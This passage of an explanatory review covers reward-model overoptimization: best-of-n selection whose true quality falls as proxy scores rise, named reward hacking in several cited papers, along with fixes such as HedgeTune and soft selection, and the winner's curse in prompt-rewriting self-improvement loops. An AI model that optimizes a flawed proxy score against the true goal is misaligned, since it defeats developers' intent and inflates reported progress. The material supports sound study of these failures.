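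As n grew, the gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. The researchers described the gold score with a formula in d, the square root of the KL divergence between the selected answers and the base model's ordinary ones. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d is 1.2 for ten answers, 2.4 for a thousand and 3.2 for 60,000. They also trained the language model on the proxy score by reinforcement learning, which needed a different formula:

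best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Both formulas give the gold score relative to the base model's average. The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000 answers, and it still fitted well when they tested it up to 60,000.

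The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the peak comes after many more answers. Reaching a peak at d = 2 takes about 150 answers. Halving β doubles the highest gold score and moves the peak to d = 4, which would take about 24 million answers.

More training data also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance. A larger language model started with better answers and gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same d. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. At equal proxy scores, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

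These smooth curves are averages over many questions. On a single question the results jump around, as with the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?":

| Answers drawn | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A description of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold judge scored the pothole above the sponge, which is the usual solution. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out the difference between the gold judge's scores and what people want. They also used language models from the GPT-3 family, so the constants they measured are now of historical interest, but later researchers have found the same rise and fall with other models.

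### Why normal errors can't explain the fall

Gao and colleagues compared their results with the shrinkage formula, corrected for errors whose average, x̄, may not be zero:

E[V | U = u] = m + r(u − m − x̄).

Besides the normal case, they prove it is approximately right when V is normal and the independent errors stay within a very narrow range, whatever their distribution.

Under this formula, the expected gold score always rises with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall, so they concluded that either the errors violated the formula's assumptions or something other than regression caused the fall.

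Under the normal model, the winner's true value averages ρσ_V e_n above the mean, and e_n is close to 1.3d for any n from 2 to 60,000. The model therefore predicts that the gold score rises in a straight line with d, like the αd term in the fitted formula. The βd² term measures how far the results depart from that line.

Differences between questions can't make the average curve fall under the normal model. Some questions may be much harder to score than others, but best-of-n compares only answers to the same question. If the curve rises for every question, the average rises too.

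### Three possible causes

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, show what any explanation has to account for. They rank the answers to a question by score and write Q(u) for the average true value of answers at percentile u. The average true value of the selected answer is then

∫ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du, with u running from 0 to 1.

The factor n uⁿ⁻¹ puts more weight on the top percentiles as n grows. With 64 answers, the winner comes from the top 1% of the score distribution 47% of the time. Gui and colleagues prove that the best-of-n curve can't have more turning points than Q. If the curve rises and then falls, Q must also turn down past some percentile, which means that answers there get worse as their scores increase.

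One possible cause is heavy-tailed error, which can make Q fall back to the average of all answers even when the error is independent of quality. But Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso found little sign of heavy tails in the two reward models they examined.

Another cause of a decline is that the size of the error depends on the quality of the answer. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) study questions whose answers are either right or wrong. They show that normally distributed errors are enough to cause a decline if right answers have the higher average score but wrong answers' scores vary more.

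Suppose half of the answers are right, and right answers are worth 1 and wrong ones 0. The reward model's scores have normal errors that average zero for both kinds of answer, with a standard deviation of 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones. Given one right answer and one wrong one, it scores the right one higher 71% of the time.

| Answers drawn | Chance that the selected answer is right |
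|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 63% |
| 100 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 21% |

When there are only a few answers, the right ones' higher average score decides most choices, but the top scorer among many comes from the far end of the distribution, where the wrong answers' wider spread matters more. An answer that scores 2 is right 69% of the time, but one that scores 5 only 12%. A hundred answers almost certainly include dozens of right ones, so the shortfall in accuracy comes entirely from choosing badly. If the score's errors had a standard deviation of 1 for both right and wrong answers, the answer selected from a hundred would be right about 93% of the time, and having more answers to choose from would raise that further.

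Yano and colleagues estimate roughly where the wrong answers catch up by setting the two groups' highest scores equal, which gives

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)²/(2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, with c for correct answers and w for wrong ones. In the example, n* is about 7, close to the true peak at 5. They also propose estimating these quantities without knowing which answers are correct, by fitting two overlapping bell curves to the scores and assuming the curve with the higher mean belongs to the correct answers. That assumption fails if the reward model scores wrong answers higher on average.

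Gao and colleagues favoured a third cause, that some answers are unlike the reward model's training data. This is the extremal type in Garrabrant's taxonomy. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to reward length even when answers are far too long. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) makes the general point that a reward model can be accurate on the base model's typical answers but inaccurate on the ones best-of-n selects.

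These causes overlap, since unfamiliar answers are one reason errors may depend on the answer. The third cause could explain why β shrank as reward models grew, but so could smaller or more even errors in the larger models.

### Evidence that separates them

If a score's errors are independent of quality, picking the top-scoring answer can't do worse on average than picking at random, no matter how heavy the errors' tails are. So if the top-scoring answers are worse than average, the errors must be related to quality. Gao's best-of-n formula eventually drops below the base model's average, but if that happens beyond the range tested, it is only an extrapolation.

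Gui and colleagues found a case in which accuracy fell as the number of answers grew. A language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote 256 answers to each problem in two collections of mathematics problems, and four reward models scored them. When the reward models saw both question and answer, no reward model had a statistically supported decline in accuracy on either collection. The researchers then hid the questions from the reward models. On the harder collection, MATH-500, one reward model, Tulu, chose correctly most often when it had four answers to choose from, and its accuracy was 6 percentage points lower with 256.

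The top 1% of answers by Tulu's score were correct 5 percentage points more often than average when Tulu scored them with the question, but 3 points less often when it scored them without the question. Independent errors in the score could make the top answers worse than average only by chance.

The researchers also masked the question but kept the usual format of a question followed by an answer. Tulu had no more information about the problem than before, yet the decline shrank to less than 1 point and was no longer significant. This suggests that the unfamiliar format caused most of the earlier decline. It is good evidence for the third cause in this one case, though a missing question departs from the training data more crudely than a strange answer does.

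*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) attributes the decline to the third cause, answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, and tests a selection rule that is cautious about such answers. With this rule, results kept improving as n grew. This suggests that unfamiliar answers were part of the problem, because otherwise caution about them should not have helped much.

A developer with some labelled answers can check for the second cause by plotting the scores of right and wrong answers separately. The usual tests of reward models won't detect it. Gui and colleagues ran simulations in which errors were larger for worse answers, and in one case selection failed even though the proxy ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

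### Hedging against the top score

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) propose ways to stop before the decline. Their condition for a rise and fall is that true quality increases with the proxy score among the lowest-scoring answers and decreases with it among the highest-scoring ones. They call reward hacking inevitable, but that is true only when this condition holds.

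In one of the paper's examples, true quality peaks at the 92nd percentile of proxy score and falls to zero at the top. The selected answer's average quality, as a share of the highest possible, is 19% when there is one answer to choose from, 68% with twelve, 32% with eighty and 3% with a thousand. The paper's algorithm, HedgeTune, uses a sample of answers with known proxy and true scores to find the number of answers, n, at which a further increase stops raising average true quality.

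True quality can change direction more than once as n grows, although they also claim that it can do so at most once, whatever the shape of the curve. Suppose the bottom 50% of answers by score are bad, the next 49% are good, the next 0.99% are bad and the top 0.01% are good. The chance of selecting a good answer is then 49% with one answer, 93% with six, 6% with five hundred and nearly 100% with a hundred thousand. This is consistent with the theorem of Gui and colleagues, because Q itself changes direction more than once. HedgeTune can therefore find a local peak or even a trough if the true curve changes direction several times.

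Another option is soft best-of-n, which picks an answer at random with probability proportional to e^(λU). At λ = 0 every answer is equally likely, and as λ grows the choice approaches ordinary best-of-n. HedgeTune can set λ for a fixed n.

To test this, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and reversed the proxy's ranking at the top. Even when only the top 5% of summaries had misleading scores, soft selection with the best λ improved the expected true reward by 10% over ordinary best-of-n when there were about 50 or more answers to choose from. The researchers built in the fault that the method is meant to correct, so the result shows how much a small fault can reduce the true reward, but not how common such faults are.

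They then trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 choices made by a larger one, and scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 questions. True quality sometimes rose and then fell even when the training labels were accurate. The decline was more pronounced when a quarter of the labels were wrong or when there was less training data. In some runs quality fell from the start, so it was best to ignore the proxy. In others it fell or stayed level and then rose. Where quality peaked, a well-chosen λ gave the same peak as ordinary best-of-n and then kept quality nearly level.

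Soft selection in that experiment therefore protected against the harm of drawing too many answers, but it didn't make the extra ones useful. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a similar result for models that control robots. The winners' scores became more over-optimistic as the number of candidate actions grew. With 75 candidates, soft selection helped only modestly, and no single setting was best on both performance measures for every type of error.

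A developer who knew the whole curve Q could do better by converting each score into an expected true value and choosing the answer with the highest one. In the example that peaks at the 92nd percentile, the developer would pick the answer closest to that percentile, and more answers would always help. But estimating Q accurately near the top takes many labelled answers, while HedgeTune requires getting only one number right.

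### Wider beam search

Beam search scores partial answers as the model writes them, whereas best-of-n scores only complete answers. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of beam search that keeps k partial solutions, generates k possible next steps for each, and keeps the k highest-scoring of the resulting k² candidates.

Their theory assumes one right candidate among n, with a quality advantage of Δ over the others, and normal errors with the same standard deviation σ for all. The right candidate gets a single draw of luck, while the best of the wrong ones gets the largest of n − 1 draws, or roughly σ√(2 log(n − 1)). Setting this equal to Δ gives their maximum useful number of candidates:

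n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ²/(2σ²)).

If Δ equals σ, n̂ is less than 3, so even a beam width of 2 is too wide. If Δ is 2.33σ, n̂ is 16, which allows a width of 4. If Δ is 3σ, n̂ is 91, which allows a width of 9. Small improvements in the scorer therefore justify a much wider search.

The decline in this model comes from assuming that every additional candidate is wrong. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) similarly argues that if the number of good answers is fixed, drawing more answers can only increase the chance of accepting a bad one. But a wider search usually finds more right candidates too, and if their share stays constant, normally distributed errors with the same spread never cause a decline. Selection also remains useful at n̂. With Δ = 2.33σ and 16 candidates, the right one has the highest score about 70% of the time, compared with 6% for a random pick. Dalal and colleagues describe their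 assumption as the hardest case and n̂ as a cautious estimate, which is a better description of n̂ than calling it the point beyond which search does harm.

Their experiment compared two scorers on 5,975 questions in ten subjects. One was perplexity, a measure of how surprising the language model finds its own text. The other was a process reward model, which a developer trains to judge whether each step of a solution is correct. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly:

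| Language model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | Process reward model, width 1 | Process reward model, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

A wider search helped all three models with the trained scorer and none with perplexity. The two declines with perplexity are less certain than they look, because the standard errors at width 4 were about 3 points. The researchers didn't measure Δ and σ, so the results match the general direction the formula predicts but don't test its numerical predictions. Perplexity may also fail for a reason outside the theory, since a wrong step can be fluent and predictable.

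In one set of biology questions, the best two candidates' perplexity scores differed by less than 0.1 in 44% of selections. In one problem, a wrong path was chosen over a right one because of a 0.009 difference in score. Dalal and colleagues suggest checking for such narrow margins, and comparing search widths 1 and 2 on a small sample, before running a wider search.

### Where more answers still help

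If a computer can check answers exactly, drawing more answers never lowers accuracy. A model that is right 5% of the time has a 99.4% chance of producing at least one right answer in a hundred attempts, and an exact checker will find it. An imperfect scorer can also approach perfect accuracy if nearly all the highest-scoring answers are right, but Yano and colleagues show that it does so much more slowly when scores are normally distributed.

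Learned scores also work well for choosing among a moderate number of answers. Besides their mathematics experiments, Gui and colleagues examined public data covering 65 combinations of task and reward model. The five tasks included mathematics, science questions, programming and following instructions, and four language models had written 32 answers to each question. Failures among the top-scoring answers were rare, and all occurred in programming, where developers can often run the code instead of relying on a learned score.

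The researchers used half of the data to choose a limit on n and the other half to test it. The limit helped on tasks where the top-scoring answers had looked bad. It did about as well as soft selection and had the advantage of showing which tasks need a limit.

This is much more encouraging than the 2022 results, but it doesn't contradict them. The public data date from 2024, and 32 answers are far fewer than 60,000. If a reward model is wrong only about the 0.1% of answers it scores highest, a test with 32 answers would probably miss the problem, because there is only a 3% chance that any of them falls in that range. With 10,000 answers, the winner would almost certainly be one of those the model is wrong about. Gui and colleagues therefore advise against assuming that a curve will keep rising beyond the largest number of answers tested.

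## Language models that keep whichever change scores best

Unlike best-of-n sampling, which selects once, a self-improvement loop selects repeatedly. A language model rewrites its own instructions, keeps the rewrite if it scores better than the current version, and then rewrites the version it kept. A version's true value is the accuracy the model would reach with it on all questions of the relevant kind. Its measured value is the model's accuracy with it on a small group of test items, called the selection set. These loops usually score every rewrite on the same items, so a version whose score was inflated by luck in one round keeps that inflated score in the next.

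Hu and Tang measured the consequences in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026). In each round, a model is given the current instruction and four questions it got wrong, and produces four rewrites of the instruction. The loop adopts the highest-scoring rewrite if it beats the current instruction. The three tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Most runs began with a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the question." and lasted 20 rounds. The researchers also estimated the instructions' true accuracy by scoring them on 600 held-out items.

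### An error that every rewrite shares

The measured gain of a rewrite is its score minus the current version's score on the same items. Hu and Tang write it as

measured gain = true gain + c + η.

The error c is the same for all four rewrites, because the loop compares them with the same current version. If that version happened to do badly on these items, all four look better than they are. The error η is each rewrite's own luck. As with charities whose estimates share an error, c doesn't affect which rewrite ranks first, so the reliability that matters within a round leaves it out:

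h_w² = σ_V²/(σ_V² + σ_η²),

where σ_V is the standard deviation of true gains among the rewrites in a round and σ_η that of their own errors. On average, the winner's true advantage over the round's average rewrite is h_w² times its measured advantage, which is the breeder's equation applied within a single round.

Suppose a round's rewrites are truly 7 points worse than the current version on average, with a standard deviation of 7 points. This is close to what Hu and Tang found in later rounds for one model on TREC. If σ_η is 6.8 points with 16 fresh selection items, h_w² is 0.51. On average, the best-scoring of four rewrites then measures 3 points better than the current version but is really about 2 points worse. With 256 items, σ_η falls to 1.7 points and h_w² rises to 0.94. The best-scoring rewrite then measures 0.4 points better on average and is really about as good as the current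 version.

The loop adopts a rewrite only when its measured gain is positive, which adds to the overstatement. If a rewrite is truly 5 points worse, and the measurement error averages zero with a standard deviation of 5 points, the loop adopts it only when the error exceeds 5 points. Such errors average 7.6 points, so when the loop adopts this rewrite, it records an average gain of 2.6 points even though the true score falls by 5.

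### Checking the formula on 600 items

In some runs, the researchers scored every rewrite on the held-out items. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often improved it, especially on TREC. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current version, depending on the model and task, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Using a larger model to write the rewrites made little difference.

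Hu and Tang then repeatedly drew a selection set from the 600 items and used the rest to estimate true gains. With 16 items in the selection set, the winner kept between 1% and 51% of its measured advantage. It kept the least where the rewrites hardly differed in true gain, because their measured differences were almost all luck. The formula's predictions were off by 0.06 on average, or by 0.03 when the researchers replaced the bell curve with the actual distribution of gains. The predictions used inputs from the same data, so they show that the formula describes the selection step well, but not that a developer could have forecast the results.

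A harder test used a prior from separate pilot runs. For rewrites that loops adopted in the first round with 16 items, the predicted average overstatement was 9.0 points, and the actual average was 9.1. The predictions were less accurate for individual tasks. For the smaller model on TREC, the predicted overstatement was 5.9 points and the actual figure was 1.9, while on Banking77 the prediction was 7.0 and the actual figure was 12.9.

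### Drift, and what a lucky current version does

When most changes are harmful, a loop can get steadily worse while its log shows only improvements. Suppose every rewrite is exactly 7 points worse than the version it would replace, and the loop draws 16 new items each round. With the errors from the earlier example, it adopts a rewrite in about half the rounds and loses 7 points each time. With 256 items, it adopts one in fewer than 1% of rounds. Writing more rewrites per round speeds up the decline, because the luckiest of them has a larger error. The loop fails because it selects as if the rewrites were as good on average as the current version, when they are worse.

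The remedy in theory is to demand a larger measured gain. For a single rewrite whose true gain averages μ, the expected true gain is positive only if

measured gain > −μσ_X²/σ_V²,

where σ_X is the standard deviation of the total error, c + η. In the example, this threshold is about 13 points with 16 items, or three extra correct answers, and less than 1 point with 256.

If the loop instead reuses the same items, the current instruction keeps any lucky score it got. Suppose that it has a true accuracy of 60% but got 12 of the 16 selection items right, for a score of 75%. A rewrite with a true accuracy of 65% would need unusual luck to beat that, so the loop will probably reject a real improvement. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. It also protects against drift, because harmful rewrites have to beat the same inflated score. Lock-in is weaker when a rewrite answers nearly all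 the items the same way as the current instruction, because its score then includes most of the same luck.

Some of the evidence fits this account. When a loop with 16 items replaced a version it had selected, the overstatement averaged 5.2 points, compared with 9.7 predicted for fresh items. But it isn't clear that lock-in blocks many real improvements. In the runs with full held-out scores, 16% of rewrites in the second half seemed better than the current version on the held-out items, but only 1.7% beat it on the selection set. Most of those apparent improvements were smaller than 1.8 points, about the uncertainty of the held-out measurement, so many may not have been real.

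In one setting, the researchers tried drawing new items every round. The loops adopted about twice as many rewrites (33 instead of 16 over three runs), a larger share of which were harmful, and ended with a gain of 14.4 points instead of 21.3. Three runs of each kind are weak evidence, but they suggest that when luck inflates the current version's score, the benefit of blocking harmful rewrites can outweigh the loss from blocking good ones.

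### The pre-registered study

These early experiments had few runs, so Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses and then ran a larger study with new held-out items and eight runs per condition. They also took the examples of wrong answers from a separate pool, so that the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. The table shows the results, in percentage points, for loops that keep whichever version scores better. The excess is the final version's score on the selection set minus its held-out accuracy.

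| Model and task | Real gain, 16 items | Excess, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items | Excess, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TREC | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

Across the four settings, the excess ranged from 13 to 20 points with the small selection set and from 1 to 5 with the large one. The reduction was statistically significant in three of the four settings and narrowly missed significance on Banking77. The size of the excess is a poor indicator of whether the loop worked. It was about as large on GSM8K, where hardly anything improved, as on TREC, where the small model more than doubled its starting accuracy of about 10%.

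*A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* gives a rule for how fast the excess should shrink. If equally good models share one set of items, the bias in the winner's average score is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so four times as many items halve it. In the second half of Hu and Tang's runs, the excess, after subtracting the starting instruction's excess, averaged 13.6 points with 16 items, 7.2 with 64 and 1.7 with 256. The first drop is close to a halving, and the second is steeper, perhaps because with more items real differences between rewrites decide more of the choices. The rule covers a single selection and the runs loop through 20 rounds, so even this rough match is partly luck.

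Larger selection sets also led to better instructions on TREC, where the real gain rose by 10.5 points for the small model and 6.4 for the larger one. On GSM8K the difference was 1.6 points, well within the noise.

### Stricter rules for accepting a change

If small selection sets let in harmful rewrites, a stricter rule should help. Hu and Tang compared three such rules with simply keeping what scores better:

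- McNemar's test, which looks only at the items that one version gets right and the other gets wrong, and requires a statistically significant advantage.
- Select-then-confirm, which picks the best rewrite on half of the items and adopts it only if it also wins on the other half.
- A Bayesian rule, which shrinks the measured gains using a prior from pilot runs and adopts a rewrite only if its expected true gain is positive.

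None of them improved whole runs. With 16 items, the Bayesian rule ended an average of 2.1 points below the simple rule, and select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below, though neither difference was statistically significant. McNemar's test did much worse on TREC, by 7.4 points with the small model and 12.3 with the larger one, because 16 items rarely produce a significant result. Over eight runs with the larger model, it adopted only one rewrite. On Banking77, where there was little to gain, adopting no rewrites worked as well as any other approach.

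The same Bayesian rule had worked when the researchers tested one decision at a time on fresh items. The simple rule lost an average of 0.47 points per decision, while the Bayesian rule gained 0.28, mainly because it adopted rewrites in 8% of cases instead of 44%. Lock-in could explain the difference, though the experiments weren't designed to isolate its effect. On a reused set, the current version's inflated score already makes the simple rule cautious after the first few rounds, and extra caution in those early rounds gives up real gains when the starting instruction is poor. The study could also have missed a benefit, but the 95% interval for the Bayesian rule's effect ran from −4.3 to +0.1 points, so any benefit was probably very small.

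### Poor and good starting instructions

A newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, started from a one-sentence instruction and gained 37 to 39 points of real accuracy on TREC and 13 to 15 on Banking77, whatever the size of the selection set. Nearly all of the gain came from the first round. Almost any detailed instruction beats "Classify the question.", so choosing by even a very noisy score can lead to an improvement.

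Hu and Tang then restarted the loop from an instruction that an earlier run had produced. On TREC, only 5% of rewrites improved on it, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 14 points. They found the same pattern in GEPA, a widely used prompt optimizer. GEPA has a model study its failures, propose new instructions and return the one with the best score on a validation set, which it reuses throughout. The table gives gains in percentage points with 16 selection or validation items:

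| Method and starting point | Task | Gain on the reused items | Gain on held-out items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, one sentence | TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| GEPA, one sentence | Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| Loop, competent instruction | TREC | 14.8 | −1.5 |
| Loop, competent instruction | Banking77 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| GEPA, its own earlier best | TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| GEPA, its own earlier best | Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 |

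On TREC, GEPA's first improvement was large, but only half as large as the scores on the reused items suggested. Its second, from a good starting point, also looked large on those items but was close to zero. A developer who saw only those scores couldn't have told which improvement was actually large. GEPA's developers measured their published gains on separate test sets, so these figures don't cast doubt on those gains.

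A larger validation set made GEPA's scores much more accurate but didn't improve the instructions it found. With 256 items and the same budget of 1,000 evaluations, the real gain on TREC was 18.9 points, practically the same as with 16, because the budget ran out after only three new candidates. Another optimizer, MIPROv2, chose from nearly the same pool of instructions whatever the size of the set. Going from 16 to 256 items raised its real gain on TREC from 5.8 to 11.4 points, though each candidate took sixteen times as many evaluations.

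### When the score measures something else

More test items help only if the score measures the right thing. In *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search*, Shrestha, Timofte and Ignatov (2026) studied programs that crop, rotate or recolour training images so that a network learns to recognize objects better. Fully training a network for every candidate program would take too much computation, so they scored each program after training a network for one epoch (a single pass through the training data). They then retrained networks for 20 epochs with the ten best programs from each search method and compared final accuracy with the early score.

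On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, early scores and final results had a correlation of 0.76, and the method with the highest early score also had the best final result. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of photographs of everyday objects, the correlation was near zero with the same type of network. On CIFAR-100, a search through 6,000 random combinations had the highest early score, 26%, and reached 50% after full training. Ten programs written by a language model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, had early scores of at most 16%, but the best reached 58% after full training.

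The researchers also ran a loop in which language models wrote new programs, scored them after one epoch and trained on pairs ordered by that score. After 27 rounds on CIFAR-100, both models' best early scores had risen by about 8 points, but their best final accuracies had fallen by 6 and 9 points. On SVHN, the same loop improved both.

Shrestha and colleagues conclude that it is better to take the best of a few candidates than the best of thousands, because a wide search finds the candidates whose scores most overstate their quality. Their results don't establish this. If score and outcome were unrelated, the top scorer among 6,000 would be no better or worse than a random pick. The language models may just have written better programs than random combination produces. The researchers acknowledge that they would need to retrain a random sample of the 6,000 to separate the two explanations.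 They also ran each training only once.

Another possibility is that the early score favours the wrong programs. Strong changes to the images slow learning at first but improve accuracy later. On CIFAR-10, a standard method called TrivialAugment scored 12 points lower than training on unchanged images after one epoch, but 4 points higher after 20. Scoring on more images wouldn't correct this error, but training for longer might. Accuracy after ten epochs had a correlation of at least 0.83 with final accuracy on all three collections. However, both figures came from the same training run, so the correlation overstates how well a separate ten-epoch test would predict final accuracy.

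### Auditing the gain

A small audit corrects the gain reported for loops that rewrite instructions. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the version after 19 rounds on 64 items not used for selection. This took 128 extra evaluations, a tenth as many as a loop with 16 selection items uses. Across 151 such runs, the gain measured on the selection items was 10.8 points too high on average, with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 15.5 points. The audit removed the average bias and cut the typical error to 5.7 points.

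An error of 5.7 points is still nearly as large as the average real gain in those runs, 6.2 points. The audit can therefore show that a method works on average over many runs, but showing whether a single run made modest progress would take a few hundred items.

Shrinking each adopted gain by the loop's own estimate of h_w² also removed nearly all of the average bias, and it needs no extra evaluations. But it left a typical error of 10.7 points, no better than an audit with 16 items. It corrected too much on TREC, where the early gains were real, and too little on the other tasks. Shrinkage within a round can't correct the error that all the rewrites share, and that error no longer averages zero when the set is reused.

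Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, estimate how well the whole procedure of searching and then deploying would do on new data, rather than how accurate one selected instruction is. Their method, SIREN, freezes a shortlist of instructions when the search ends and takes a separate pool of items. It repeatedly splits the pool in two, uses one part to weight the shortlisted instructions and the other to score them, then averages the results and calculates a confidence interval. In tests with eleven open models, reporting the winner's own score sometimes changed the conclusion about whether tuning had beaten the default instruction.

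SIREN estimates the performance of a rule that picks instructions at random according to their weights. In the main experiments, each weight is proportional to e raised to the power of the score, with scores between 0 and 1. If one instruction scores 0.9 and another scores 0.6, the first gets only 57% of their combined weight. A developer who always deploys the top instruction would usually do better than this estimate. The formula allows weights that favor high scores more strongly, but the proof of the confidence intervals requires the weights to change smoothly with the scores.

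### Agents and retrained models

Hu and Tang tested loops that changed only instructions, on tasks with a single correct answer, and the largest model they used to rewrite the instructions had 27 billion parameters. They expect a larger winner's curse on tasks where the same system gets different results from one attempt to the next, as AI agents often do, but they didn't test any tasks of that kind.

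Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Calibrated Optimization*, ran a similar loop on agents, with a coding model editing the program that surrounds a fixed language model. They compared an ordinary loop with one that also keeps written notes on which edits worked and why. On all five benchmarks, the programs chosen by both loops scored lower on held-out tasks than on the tasks used to select them. The loop with notes still led on the held-out tasks every time, by margins similar to those on the selection tasks. In GAIA, a test of web research and tool use, it led by 15 percentage points on both sets. If two methods overstate their results by about the same amount, the error largely cancels in a comparison. The drop in scores isn't a clean measure of the winner's curse, because on two benchmarks the researchers had removed tasks with unstable results from the selection set only.

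Self-training changes the model itself by training it on its own answers. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) checked how much progress their tests would show if the model had not changed. They gave Qwen3-8B, before any self-training, 128 attempts at each of 60 competition mathematics problems, and it never solved 25 of them. When they tested the same model again, it solved 7 of those 25, each exactly once. A common measure would count these as new abilities. This is regression toward the mean, starting from low scores rather than high ones, because choosing problems with no successes selects partly for bad luck.

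Requiring two successes removed all seven, but across 110 comparisons of the untrained model with itself, 5.8% of the unsolved problems still passed this stricter test. The researchers therefore pooled eleven evaluations of the untrained model, for a total of 1,408 attempts per problem, and tested each later result against that baseline.

By this standard, training Qwen3-8B on a stronger model's answers improved its results on 8 to 11 of the 22 problems it had rarely or never solved, while three forms of self-training improved its results on at most two. After self-training, between 88 and 106 of a separate set of 1,163 medium-difficulty problems went from mostly solved to mostly unsolved, compared with about 8 when the researchers retested the untrained model.
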